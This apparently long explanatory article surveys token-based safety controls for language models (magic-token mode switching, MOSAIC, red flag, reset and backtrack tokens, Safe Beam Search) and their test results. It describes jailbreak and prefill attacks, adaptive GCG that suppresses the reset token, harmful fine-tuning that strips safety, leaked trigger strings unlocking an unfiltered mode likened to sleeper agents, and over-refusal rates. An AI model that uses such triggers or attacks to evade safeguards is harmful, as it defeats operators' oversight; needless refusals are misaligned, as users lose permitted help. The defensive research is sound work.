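Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, added the tokens after pretraining, to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They gave the model 10,977 English prompts together with a written safety policy covering 14 categories of risk. For each prompt, the model itself wrote three answers:

- a constructive answer, which stays within the policy and tries to offer something useful;
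- an unfiltered answer, which ignores the policy;
- a short refusal.

Every prompt therefore appears in the training data with three different answers. Each kind of answer has its own "magic token", a random string of eight letters and digits in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that the user normally does not see. With x for the prompt, b for the kind of answer and y for the answer itself, training minimises the standard loss:

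L = −Σ log p(y | x, b)

The same prompt comes with all three answers, so the prompt alone does not determine which one the model should write. The model can reduce the loss only by relying on the token.

In normal use the operator inserts the constructive token. If a moderation system flags a request, it can insert the refusing token instead. The unfiltered token is for the developer's own safety tests. Averaged over five English test sets, the tokens produced these answers:

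| Token inserted | Constructive answers | Refusals | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 0.4% | 67.8% |

One of the sets, XSTest, shows what the refusing token does when a harmless request is flagged by mistake. It contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. With the refusing token, the model refused 84% of all 450 requests. That is about 378 refusals, so even if it refused every unsafe request, it refused at least about 178 harmless ones, or 71% of them. With the constructive token, it refused only 1% of all 450. An operator whose flags are often wrong would therefore do better to use the constructive token for most flagged requests and save the refusing token for the most dangerous subjects.

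The constructive mode is also much safer than the original Qwen3-8B, but the token explains little of that gain. Si and colleagues use a "Constructive Safety Score" out of 100, which gives full marks for a safe and useful answer and half marks for a refusal. The original model scored 78.3. Without any token, it scored 77.6 after training on constructive answers it had written separately from the other two kinds, and 93.0 after training on constructive answers it had written alongside them. Training on all three kinds with their tokens raised the score to 97.6.

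About three quarters of the improvement came from how the model wrote its training answers. A conventional second round of training, which taught the model to prefer constructive answers to the others, also reached 97.6 without tokens. The tokens make it possible to switch behaviour, and they require one round of training instead of two.

The extra safety reduced helpfulness. In a further test on six sets of mostly harmful requests, three guard models voted on whether each answer was safe. The original model gave safe answers 70.8% of the time, and a bilingual version in constructive mode did so 97.4% of the time, but average helpfulness fell from 0.50 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that fall is intended, because a complete answer to a harmful request also raises the helpfulness score.

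Si and colleagues also looked for the switch in the logits of the first token of each answer, where the effects of safety training are usually strongest. For each answer they compared a, its average distance from answers of the same kind, with b, its average distance from the nearest other kind:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average of s is near 1 when the kinds form tight, separate groups and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.131 with the tokens and 0.033 for the original model. The groups still overlap considerably at 0.131; for example, s is 0.13 when a is 0.40 and b is 0.46. The comparison also favours the new model, because its figure covers answers in all three modes and the original model has only one mode. The table of answers above is better evidence that the switch works.

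The bilingual version adds tokens that select either an American safety policy or one based on Chinese regulations. It scored 97.5 on the English tests and 95.1 on the Chinese ones. The technique can evidently enforce whatever policy the operator writes, including political restrictions that other people would not call safety.

### Can safety depend on a secret string?

Anyone who can insert the right string can turn on the unfiltered mode built into the model with magic tokens, whereas someone who wants harmful answers from an ordinary safety-trained model has to get around its training. Si and colleagues compare their design with "sleeper agents", models that other researchers trained to behave well until a hidden trigger appears. They say their tokens differ because they are openly documented controls for secure, audited settings, and the unfiltered mode exists for internal tests. The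 purposes do differ, but the two models work in much the same way for someone who has obtained the string.

Their technical defence is that the strings are random and never leave the operator's server. Guessing one is unrealistic, since eight lowercase letters and digits allow 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, combinations. They also tested the bilingual model without a valid string. Its English score was 94.0 with no system prompt and 90.8 with random strings, compared with 97.5 with the constructive token. A wrong guess therefore leaves the model somewhat less safe than usual but still much safer than the original Qwen3-8B.

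Neither test covers a string that has leaked, and the system prompt is a poor place to keep a secret. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, advises that the system prompt should not be "considered a secret" or "used as a security control". According to the internet security company Akamai, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list widened this entry into a category called "Hidden Context Exposure".

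A leaked string would also be harder to replace than a stolen password, because the model has learned it in training and the operator cannot simply choose a new one. A company that runs the model on its own servers could block the most obvious way to exploit a leak by deleting the string from everything users send, but this would not stop someone who had a copy of both the weights and the string.

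The developers' decision supports the objection. They say in their release note, *LLMs Safety Control*, that they withheld the full model because of the unfiltered mode's risks. They instead published TinyR1-Safety-8B, a variant with no unfiltered mode or secret strings. The operator selects its behaviour with ordinary written instructions.

Removing the mode seems to have reduced safety only slightly. In the test with three guard models, TinyR1-Safety-8B gave safe answers 96.7% of the time in its constructive mode, compared with 97.4% for the withheld model. A developer who needs unfiltered answers for testing can keep a separate model, but then has two models to maintain.

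But even with the unfiltered mode removed, there was still a risk of choosing the wrong mode. In TinyR1-Safety-8B's general mode, which puts following instructions first, the share of safe answers dropped to 62.4%, below the original Qwen3-8B's 70.8%. Anyone who can write the system prompt can select this mode without knowing any secret.

Several of the same researchers later tried to limit how much a setting can change. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that one mode for a whole product is too coarse, since a medical chatbot should discuss drugs but still refuse to help build weapons. Their model, PACT, first checks each request against a fixed list of serious risks. If it finds none, it applies the operator's own rules, which say for each category whether to comply, redirect the user or refuse. The model writes the category and the action before it answers.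 Without this step, its score for following new rules fell from 0.557 to 0.234.

The researchers call the fixed list "non-overridable", but the model has learned to apply it only from examples. In two tests where the operator's rules allowed risky content, when the model detected a serious risk, its answers were safe 99.4% of the time in one and 83.3% in the other, which was much smaller.

### Tokens that can only add restrictions

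A token that can only make the model stricter has little need to be secret. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a safety-trained model, leave its weights unchanged, and train a few control tokens for each subject that an operator may want to restrict, for example on a child's account. Their five categories are addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, and they chose requests that ordinary chatbots answer.

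A language model turns each token of text into a vector, a list of numbers, before any other processing. MOSAIC's control tokens are new vectors that don't correspond to any text. MOSAIC places them in front of the request and adjusts their numbers until the model behaves as intended, without changing the model itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so five vectors have 20,480. The fine-tuning that the researchers used for comparison adjusts 33.6 million numbers.

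The training has one loss for requests that the model should refuse and another for those it should answer. If request x belongs to a restricted category, the target is a fixed refusal with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Writing z for the control vectors, the loss is:

L_refuse = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | z, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

It falls as the vectors make this refusal more probable. On its own, it could teach the model to refuse everything whenever the vectors are present. For all other requests, the researchers therefore compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the vectors:

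L_answer = L_LM + λ D(p_without ‖ p_with)

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting a normal answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities without and with the vectors. Suppose the unchanged model would begin a harmless answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and the vectors shift this to 60% and 40%. Then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23, and training pushes the vectors back towards having no effect. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments, and over-refusal was lowest for λ between 0.8 and 1.2.

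An operator may also want to restrict several categories at once. Five categories can be combined in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways, and each new category roughly doubles that number. Peng and colleagues therefore use a fixed amount of training data for each number of active categories, divided among the combinations of that size. Vectors they trained separately worked badly together. The rate of correct refusals was around 50% with two categories active and around 33% with three, roughly what one would expect if only one set of vectors had any effect.

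The results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5 as the LLM judge, were:

| Method | Correct refusals, one category | Over-refusal, one category | Correct refusals, four categories | Over-refusal, four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76.7% | 10.2% | 44.5% | 13.9% |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 79.8% | 29.1% | 76.4% | 28.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 7.3% | 98.9% | 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, two vectors | 99.8% | 7.1% | 100.0% | 5.9% |
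| MOSAIC, five vectors | 99.8% | 4.3% | 100.0% | 1.8% |

MOSAIC correctly refused 99.8% of the 500 test requests from the restricted categories, and fine-tuning 99.4%. The difference is about two requests, which is too small to matter. MOSAIC's gain is in reducing over-refusal, which here means refusing requests outside the active categories. With one category active, five vectors cut over-refusal from 7.3% to 4.3%. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 10.3% to 8.4%.

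Over-refusal falls further when four categories are active. Peng and colleagues suggest that training on combinations teaches the model a more precise boundary. The test may also get easier, because only one of the five sensitive categories is then left for the model to refuse by mistake.

Written instructions did worst, and they got worse as the list of restrictions grew. They also take about 100 tokens per category, while MOSAIC uses five. The vectors hardly affected the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.552 without them and 0.551 with them. The researchers could also add a category later without retraining the existing vectors. When they added a third, correct refusals stayed above 99%.

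A leak of these vectors would do little harm, since they can only make a model refuse more. Without them, the model is the original Llama, with whatever safety training it already had. For the same reason, MOSAIC cannot fix a model with weak basic safety unless someone also trains vectors for the dangerous subjects.

It is unknown how well MOSAIC would resist attack. The paper calls its rate of correct refusals a "defense success rate", but the test used only undisguised requests about subjects such as betting and horror. The 2020 calm token worked in ordinary conversations but failed under provocation, so MOSAIC's 99.8% rate does not mean that only 0.2% of attacks would succeed.

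## How can a model flag its own unsafe text with a special token?

Researchers train the model to predict a special token when its own answer turns harmful, and the operator's software checks for it at every step. If the token appears, the software can stop the answer, or the model can start again or repair the harmful part. A control token instead passes the operator's choice to the model, so someone has to judge the risk before inserting it.

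### Adding a flag without changing the answers

In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) added such a token to three open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5. They took a spare special token from each model's vocabulary and trained the model to predict it at any point in a harmful answer. The token resembles SafeBeam's harmfulness tag, but developers can add it to a finished model with brief fine-tuning.

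In each harmful training answer, the researchers pick a random position i, usually near the start, and insert the flag there. The loss has three terms. The first teaches the model to predict the flag. With x for the request, y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the harmful answer, and r for the flag, it is:

L_flag = −Σⱼ log p(r | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁), for j from k to i

This term falls as the flag becomes more likely at every position from k to i. A higher k keeps the model from learning to flag an answer that has barely begun. k was 16 for Mistral and 0 for the other two models.

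The second term protects the text after the flag. It compares the model's predictions for the rest of the answer with those of the original model, p₀, which sees no flag:

D_after = D(p(rest | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, r) ‖ p₀(rest | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The harmful answer therefore continues as it would have without the flag, so the model has to learn only one new token. Ordinary safety training has to turn a whole harmful answer into a refusal, and Xhonneux and colleagues argue that such large changes damage a model's other abilities.

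The third term protects harmless answers, by comparing the new and original models on 5,000 ordinary requests:

D_harmless = D(p(y | x) ‖ p₀(y | x))

This term also discourages false flags, because the original model gives the spare token almost no probability. The total loss weights this term at 8, the flag term at 3 and D_after at 1. None of the terms makes the harmful words more likely, so developers can combine the flag with existing safety training.

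### Reading a flag that the model rarely prints

The simplest way to use the flag is to wait for the model to print it. But if the flag has a probability of 0.001, sampling will choose it only about once in 1,000 tries. An operator can make it appear more often by adding a constant b, called a logit bias, to its logit. This changes its probability from p to:

p_new = p eᵇ / (1 − p + p eᵇ)

If the flag has probability p = 0.001, a bias of b = 6.9 raises that probability to 0.5. A smaller b would make the flag appear less often, so b controls how sensitive the system is.

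Xhonneux and colleagues use a simpler method that checks the flag's probability at each step and marks the response as harmful if the probability ever passes a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation. The system can also check text that the model did not write, such as a harmful opening supplied by an attacker.

The threshold was 0.001 for Llama and Phi and 0.01 for Mistral. A flag probability of 0.1% is enough to trigger an alarm in Llama and Phi, so these numbers are not estimates of the chance that a text is harmful. An operator also cannot copy a threshold from one model to another, since the right value can differ tenfold.

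### How well the flag worked

The researchers tested the models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and 159 harmless ones. They counted an attack as stopped if GPT-4o judged that the model had refused, or if the flag passed its threshold. A complete harmful answer therefore counts as a successful defence if it was flagged, which is fair only if the operator then withholds it.

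By this measure, all three models stopped nearly every attack that supplied the start of a harmful answer, and nearly every attack that sampled up to 16 answers to the same request. They also did very well against PAIR, an automated attack that needs no access to the weights. They did much worse against GCG, which uses the weights, but still better than the original models.

The researchers also compared the flag with CAT, which trains a model to refuse under simulated attacks. On Llama, CAT failed to refuse most requests when the attacker had supplied the opening of the answer. Its performance on the harmless requests also fell by 4%, which the researchers attribute to over-refusal, while the flag left performance close to the original. A version of the flag that could appear only at the start of an answer did worse against every attack, clearly so against GCG and slightly so against the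 others.

The training data contained only single exchanges, so Xhonneux and colleagues also placed 50 harmful requests after each of 50 ordinary conversations. The flag's probability rose as reliably after long conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens as after short ones.

There is less evidence on false positives. Even if the model flagged none of the 159 harmless requests, its actual false-positive rate could be almost 2%, which is enough to make most flags wrong when harmful requests are rare. Most of the harmless requests came from general conversations and only 40 imitated the wording of harmful ones, so the test provides little evidence about innocent questions that sound alarming.

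### Putting the flag back after harmful fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and about 100 harmful examples can be enough to undo its safety training. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether a provider could restore the flag after such fine-tuning. They stored the changes from their flag training in a LoRA module, a small set of numbers that a provider can add to a model's weights. They then fine-tuned the original Llama on harmful examples and added the module to the result.

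The restored flag still detected harmful answers well, but the version limited to the start of the answer performed poorly. Lowering the threshold caught more harmful answers but also flagged more harmless ones, so the fine-tuning attack still weakened the defense. A module made from CAT also improved safety, though it had no threshold to adjust, and combining it with the flag improved safety further.

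The module is practical only if it leaves a customer's legitimate training intact. The researchers checked this with benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 24.1% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 61.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with the safety module | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned, with the module added twice | 59.4% |

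Because the module preserved the gain, a provider can add it to every customer's model without working out which customers had bad intentions. The module offers no protection once someone has their own copy of the weights, because they can leave it out or ignore the flag.

### Starting the answer again

A flag leaves the operator to decide how to respond, but researchers can also train the model to recover by itself. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, 2024) did this with a reset token. When the model prints the token, the system discards everything written so far and shows the user only what follows. The model can still see the discarded text, which may help it avoid repeating the mistake.

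The researchers built the training examples from pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request. They cut each unsafe answer at random points until a guard model, Llama Guard 2, classified the fragment as unsafe. The language model then learned to follow this fragment with the reset token and the safe answer. As with the red flag token, the loss did not reward the model for writing the unsafe fragment.

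After this first stage, Llama 3 8B used the token on only 0.2% of the test requests. The second stage was preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better answer reset after an unsafe fragment and the worse one continued. In other pairs, the better answer was safe throughout, and the worse one reset unnecessarily and became unsafe. After this stage, Llama reset on 49.9% of the requests.

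Xhonneux and colleagues object that preference training of this kind may make harmful openings more likely, since the preferred answer sometimes contains one. But both answers in such a pair share the same opening, so its probability cancels out of the loss. Training could still make these openings more likely indirectly, because changing the weights for one prediction also affects others.

The main test used 1,033 harmful requests, and the comparison models had the same training data without resets:

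| Measure | Llama 3 8B, no reset | Llama 3 8B, reset | Gemma 2 2B, no reset | Gemma 2 2B, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, greedy decoding | 5.2% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Unsafe answers, sampling | 14.4% | 2.8% | 25.2% | 7.6% |
| At least one unsafe answer in ten samples | 66% | 16% | over 80% | 39% |
| Helpfulness (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.68 | 7.12 | 5.20 | 4.96 |

The gain is larger with sampling, which most chatbots use. Helpfulness rose for one model and fell for the other, so there is no clear sign of a general loss.

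Llama reset on about half of the requests, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only one in twenty. Many resets must have been unnecessary, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. On these requests, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second and cut the useful text produced per second by 12%. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of that slowdown and kept safety similar, but lowering it by 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

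The reset method had less favourable results in the later *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), which applied it to a Llama model trained to reason before answering. It helped against some attacks, but it made the model less safe when an attacker supplied the opening of its output, and it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The paper was promoting a rival method, which uses no special token and rewards a model for recovering from flawed reasoning. Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Improves Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, had more success with a special token that makes a reasoning model reflect on what it has written. Their harmfulness measure fell from 13.8% to 4.1%.

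### Removing one bad sentence

Starting again wastes a lot of text if only a small part is harmful. Suppose a user asks for advice on interviewing job applicants, and the model writes 400 useful tokens followed by a sexist sentence of 20 tokens. A complete answer would need a replacement sentence of the same length and another 180 tokens. If the system detects the problem at the end of the bad sentence, the options compare as follows:

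| Response | Total tokens written | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 420 | The first 400 tokens, without an ending |
| Restart | 1,021 | A new answer of 600 tokens |
| Edit by repeating and replacing the sentence | 642 | The original answer with one sentence changed |
| Edit by deleting the sentence and continuing | 622 | The original answer with one sentence changed |

Editing is best here. If the user had asked for help with a crime, the other 400 tokens would probably be harmful too, so stopping or restarting would make more sense than changing one sentence. On services that display text as it is generated, a short delay is enough to edit the bad sentence before the user sees it, while a restart may have to remove a whole answer that the user has already read.

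In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace their own harmful text. The model prints a backtrack token, copies the harmful passage, prints a replace token and writes a safe version before continuing. The tokens can name the category of harm, such as toxicity or bias. An operator can then make one category of correction less likely, for example when a medical researcher needs answers that a general medical policy would remove.

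One test of this used answers that began normally and then turned toxic, and Gemini 2.0 judged how the model continued them. Across 100 cases, Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully 52% of the time after ordinary instruction training, 45% with resetting and 9% with BSAFE. This test favors BSAFE, because resetting was meant for answers that are harmful from the start. But BSAFE also reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 61.0% to 5.7% on 300 harmful requests from a separate dataset, HEx-PHI.

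BSAFE did not seem to make Gemma worse on two math tests, which check only whether the final answer is correct. Gemma solved 66.6% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 66.4% before, and its score on MATH, a harder test, stayed at 35.4%. Several of the same researchers later had Gemini 2.0 compare complete answers to chatbot requests, and a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of the time against an ordinary instruction-trained model. They blamed the training data, in which another model had written generic questions and mediocre answers.

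### Learning from its own mistakes

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) made three changes to BSAFE. The first is a shorter command. The model names the category of harm, prints a token meaning "delete the last X tokens", and continues its answer. The operator's software then removes the passage from the displayed text. When a correction was needed, this method used an average of 72.6 fewer tokens than BSAFE.

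The second change, BSAFE+, is better training data. The researchers take good answers from the model they are training and insert a harmful passage into each, so they know exactly how much the model should delete and how the answer should continue. In the same comparison of complete answers, a model trained on this data won 49.4% of the time, practically a tie.

The third change is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. A language model that acts as a critic decides which case applies:

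| What the model did | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Left harmful text in the answer | −1 |
| Deleted harmful text and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted harmful text but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |

These scores imply their own threshold for deleting a passage. Let q be the chance that the passage is harmful, and assume that the rest of the answer is safe and that every repair works. Deleting the passage scores q − 0.5(1 − q) on average and leaving it scores (1 − q) − q, so deletion is better when q is above 0.43. A successful repair also scores as highly as an answer that needed none, so the model has no direct reason to avoid the mistake.

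The researchers tested the method on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, and on answers into which they had inserted harmful text partway through. The ASRs for Llama 3 8B were:

| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful text inserted partway |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 27% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 25% | 61% |
| Circuit Breakers | 20% | 18% |
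| BSAFE+ | 16% | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning with backtracking | 1% | 3% |

Circuit Breakers, an earlier method, disrupts the model's internal state when harmful text is about to appear, which often makes the output incoherent. The better training data accounts for nearly all of the improvement on inserted text, but reinforcement learning makes the larger difference on harmful requests.

The results did not depend on a highly accurate critic. The main critic was about 98% accurate on 100 test cases. Replacing it with one that was 82% accurate raised the attack success rate on harmful requests only from 1–2% to 2–4% across the models tested.

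The finished models did about as well as before on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Llama's score on MMLU, for example, went from 66.3% to 66.6%. But none of these tests contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't measure whether the model deletes useful text or refuses too often.

Backtracking tokens can also help protect a model during fine-tuning. Sel and colleagues ran the BSAFE model on each new training text. Wherever it gave the backtracking tokens a combined probability above 0.01, training preserved those tokens' probabilities instead of teaching the model to continue the text. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the ASR on HEx-PHI with a supplied opening was 7.7%, compared with 80.3% for an older method that protects only the first few tokens of an answer. A provider can use this method only if it controls the fine-tuning, whereas it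 can add the red flag module afterwards.

### What happens when the model misses the harm

If the model doesn't flag harmful text, all these systems let it through. Sel, Keshava and colleagues measured this effect by preventing their finished model from generating backtracking tokens. Its attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, or to 7% when they blocked the tokens only in the middle of an answer.

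Attacks can also make the signal less likely. Zhang and colleagues reported how often their models reset under four attacks, including an adaptive version of GCG that they designed to suppress the reset token:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B, ASR without resets | Llama 3 8B, ASR with resets | Llama 3 8B, answers with a reset | Gemma 2 2B, ASR with resets | Gemma 2 2B, answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
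| Supplied opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| Adaptive GCG | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% | 27.5% | 34.5% |

AutoDAN, which produces long prompts unlike anything in the training data, was the most successful attack on both models with resets. Gemma reset in fewer than a quarter of cases. Llama failed to reset in only 15.5% of cases, but 37.0% of the attacks succeeded. In at least 21.5% of all attacks, then, Llama printed the reset token and still went on to give a harmful answer, with the attacker's prompt still in its context.

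An operator could prevent this second kind of failure by showing a stock refusal after every reset. But then an unnecessary reset would give the user a refusal instead of just a short delay.

The results may miss some harmful text because Llama Guard 2 both selected the unsafe fragments for the reset training and graded the final answers. If it classifies some kind of harmful text as safe, the model gets no reset training on that kind of text, and the test does not count the resulting failures.

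A model that fails to flag harmful text may still have information about the harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that the internal states for harmful and harmless answers overlapped at the last word the model had written but separated clearly at special tokens inserted after it. A model may therefore continue a harmful text even though a better-placed check would detect the problem. Operators can also have a separate guard model trigger the rollback, which takes more computation but does not rely on the writing model to report its own mistakes.

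## How does Safe Beam Search work, and how much safer does it make a model?

Safe Beam Search (SafeBeam) compares several possible continuations at each step and drops those most likely to be followed by the harmfulness tag. It does this before the model commits to a continuation, whereas reset and backtrack tokens undo text the model has already written. Maini and colleagues, who published SafeBeam in 2025, insert the tag during pretraining, earlier than reset and backtrack tokens enter training.

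### How the model learns the tag

The classifier that scores web text from 0 to 5 identifies unsafe passages, and a program inserts the tag only in those. Each word after the first has a 5% chance of getting a tag before it, so a 200-word unsafe passage gets about ten tags. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so developers do not need a special loss like the one for the red flag token.

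Maini and colleagues also tried inserting tags at 3% and 10% of positions, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR). They describe 5% as a balance between keeping the tags sparse and including enough for the model to learn from. During instruction tuning, they added some tagged answers from a safety dataset so that the model would keep recognising the tag.

The tags are placed at random, so each one applies to the whole passage rather than to the words beside it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Safe Data* that a tag may come before the harmful sentence, so it doesn't show whether the text so far is harmful. An early tag can be useful in a search, where the warning has to come before the harmful sentence. But harmless sentences in unsafe passages get tags too, so the model may learn to predict the tag in any text that resembles such a passage, such as a sober report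 about a crime.

Maini and colleagues do not give the minimum harmfulness score at which a passage receives tags. If it was 1, the tag also marks mild swearing and passing mentions of religion, and SafeBeam will steer away from those too.

### One step of the search

SafeBeam has two settings: k, the number of partial texts it keeps, and N, the number of next tokens it tries for each. At every step it does the following:

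1. It extends each of the k partial texts with its N most probable next tokens, which gives kN candidates.
2. It adds the log-probability of the new token to the total for the partial text. Adding logarithms ranks the candidates in the same order as multiplying probabilities.
3. It runs the model on each candidate and reads the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next.
4. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
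5. It keeps the k most probable candidates among the rest.

When the answer is finished, SafeBeam returns the most probable text in the beam.

Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "My neighbour's music kept me awake again, so tonight I will". With k = 2 and N = 3, the beam holds "break his" (probability 0.2) and "ask him" (probability 0.1). The table uses base-10 logarithms, so a log-probability of −1 means a probability of 0.1.

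| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Tag probability | Ordinary beam search | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| break his windows | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.045 | keeps | discards as risky |
| ask him to | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | −1.3 | 0.003 | keeps | keeps |
| break his speakers | 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 | −1.6 | 0.030 | drops | discards as risky |
| ask him about | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | −2.0 | 0.001 | drops | keeps |
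| break his stereo | 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 | −2.4 | 0.022 | drops | discards as risky |
| ask him nicely | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | −3.0 | 0.004 | drops | drops as improbable |

Ordinary beam search keeps the two most probable candidates, one of which is about breaking windows. SafeBeam instead keeps "ask him to" and "ask him about". Because both begin with "ask him", the search can no longer produce text that begins with "break his".

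Step 3 is necessary because the tag probability right after "break his" is the same whichever word comes next. SafeBeam can distinguish "break his windows" from "break his record" only by checking the tag probability after adding the last word.

The choice of N affects how much the model's ordinary probabilities influence which candidates survive. If N is 2, there are 2k candidates and the filter leaves exactly k, so the tag alone decides which survive. A larger N leaves more candidates for the model to choose among by probability, and makes it more likely that a safe continuation is available. If an attacker has supplied the start of a harmful answer, the words that would begin a refusal may be too improbable to be among the N candidates, in which case SafeBeam cannot choose them.

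### Why a risky text has a tag probability of only 5%

A tag probability of 0.045 looks low for a sentence about breaking windows, but it is close to the maximum. Even in text that is plainly unsafe, only about one position in 20 has a tag, so a well-calibrated model (one whose probabilities match how often things happen) should never go far above 0.05. If q is the chance that the text belongs to an unsafe passage, then:

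p(tag) = 0.05 × q

Dividing the tag probability by 0.05 recovers q, the chance that the text belongs to an unsafe passage. In the example, q is 90% for "break his windows", 44% for "break his stereo" and 6% for "ask him to". A 50% threshold on the tag probability itself would never detect anything, because that probability can't exceed 5%.

The tag probability should also fall as an answer grows longer without a tag. Long unsafe passages in training almost always contained tags, so their absence is evidence that a text is safe. Suppose an answer's wording suggests a 90% chance that it is unsafe, or odds of 9 to 1. If the answer then runs for 100 words without a tag, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, in an unsafe passage, the odds shrink to 0.053 to 1. This makes q about 5% and the tag probability 0.0025.

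This would be a serious problem for a system with a fixed threshold, since a threshold of 0.02 would flag the text at the start but not 100 words later. It affects SafeBeam less because all candidates at a given step have gone about equally long without a tag, so the missing tags lower all their probabilities without changing which is riskiest. These figures describe an ideal model, and Maini and colleagues do not report how closely their own models' tag probabilities match them.

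The position of the tags also matters. In Maini and colleagues' procedure, tags come only between words, but a long word may consist of several tokens. A candidate that stops mid-word would then have a tag probability near zero however dangerous it was, and the filter would favour it. This problem disappears if tags can also come between the tokens of a word, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method that way.

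### The filter always discards half

SafeBeam compares candidates with one another rather than with a fixed standard, so it discards half of them even when all are harmless. In a soup recipe, "chop the onions" might have a tag probability of 0.00003 and "peel the onions" 0.00002. That meaningless difference can decide which one SafeBeam keeps.

If the tag probabilities for a harmless prompt were pure noise, the filter would discard the most probable candidate half of the time. With six candidates, the two most probable ones would both survive in only 4 of the 20 possible outcomes. SafeBeam's output would then usually differ from that of ordinary beam search, with no gain in safety. The effect on quality may be small if the alternatives are about equally good, as they are for onions. It could be larger in a mathematical proof or a computer program, where often only one next token is right.

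The filter has the opposite weakness when every candidate is unsafe. If all six tag probabilities in the example lay between 0.040 and 0.050, three candidates would still pass, and SafeBeam would continue with two of them. The rule cannot trigger a refusal, so the model refuses only if the first words of a refusal are among the candidates and are selected.

The tag is itself a token, so it can be among the candidates and end up in the text. Sam and colleagues stop an answer early only when this happens, and they count it separately as a "shortcircuit". They suggest a live service could then show a standard refusal. An operator could also add a fixed threshold and stop when even the safest candidate exceeds it, or skip the filter when all candidates are far below it. The threshold would have to be well under 0.05 and allow for the decline in longer answers.

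Unlike sampling, SafeBeam always gives the same answer to the same prompt, an advantage that doesn't depend on its filter. Attackers therefore gain nothing by repeating a prompt in the hope of a harmful answer, although rewording it may still help. Ordinary users also can't get a different version of an answer by repeating their prompt.

### How much computation it takes

At each step, ordinary beam search runs the model once for each of the k partial texts. SafeBeam runs it once for each of the kN candidates, so it needs about N times as much computation. Each run gives both the candidate's tag probability and its next-token probabilities, which the following step can reuse.

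Sam and colleagues used 10 beams and answers of up to 256 tokens, but they do not state N. If N were also 10, the numbers would be:

| Decoding method | Model runs per token | Model runs for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1 | 256 |
| Ordinary beam search | 10 | about 2,560 |
| SafeBeam | 100 | about 25,600 |

A graphics processor can handle many of these runs at once, so the user does not wait 100 times as long, but the operator can serve far fewer people with the same hardware. Beam search also makes it harder to show an answer as the model writes it, because only words shared by all the partial texts are certain to appear in the final answer.

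To reduce computation, the search could check the tag for only the 2k most probable candidates. In the example, these are the first four, and discarding the riskier half leaves "ask him to" and "ask him about", as before. This needs only twice the computation of ordinary beam search for any N. But it could miss a safer candidate further down the list when the most probable ones are all harmful.

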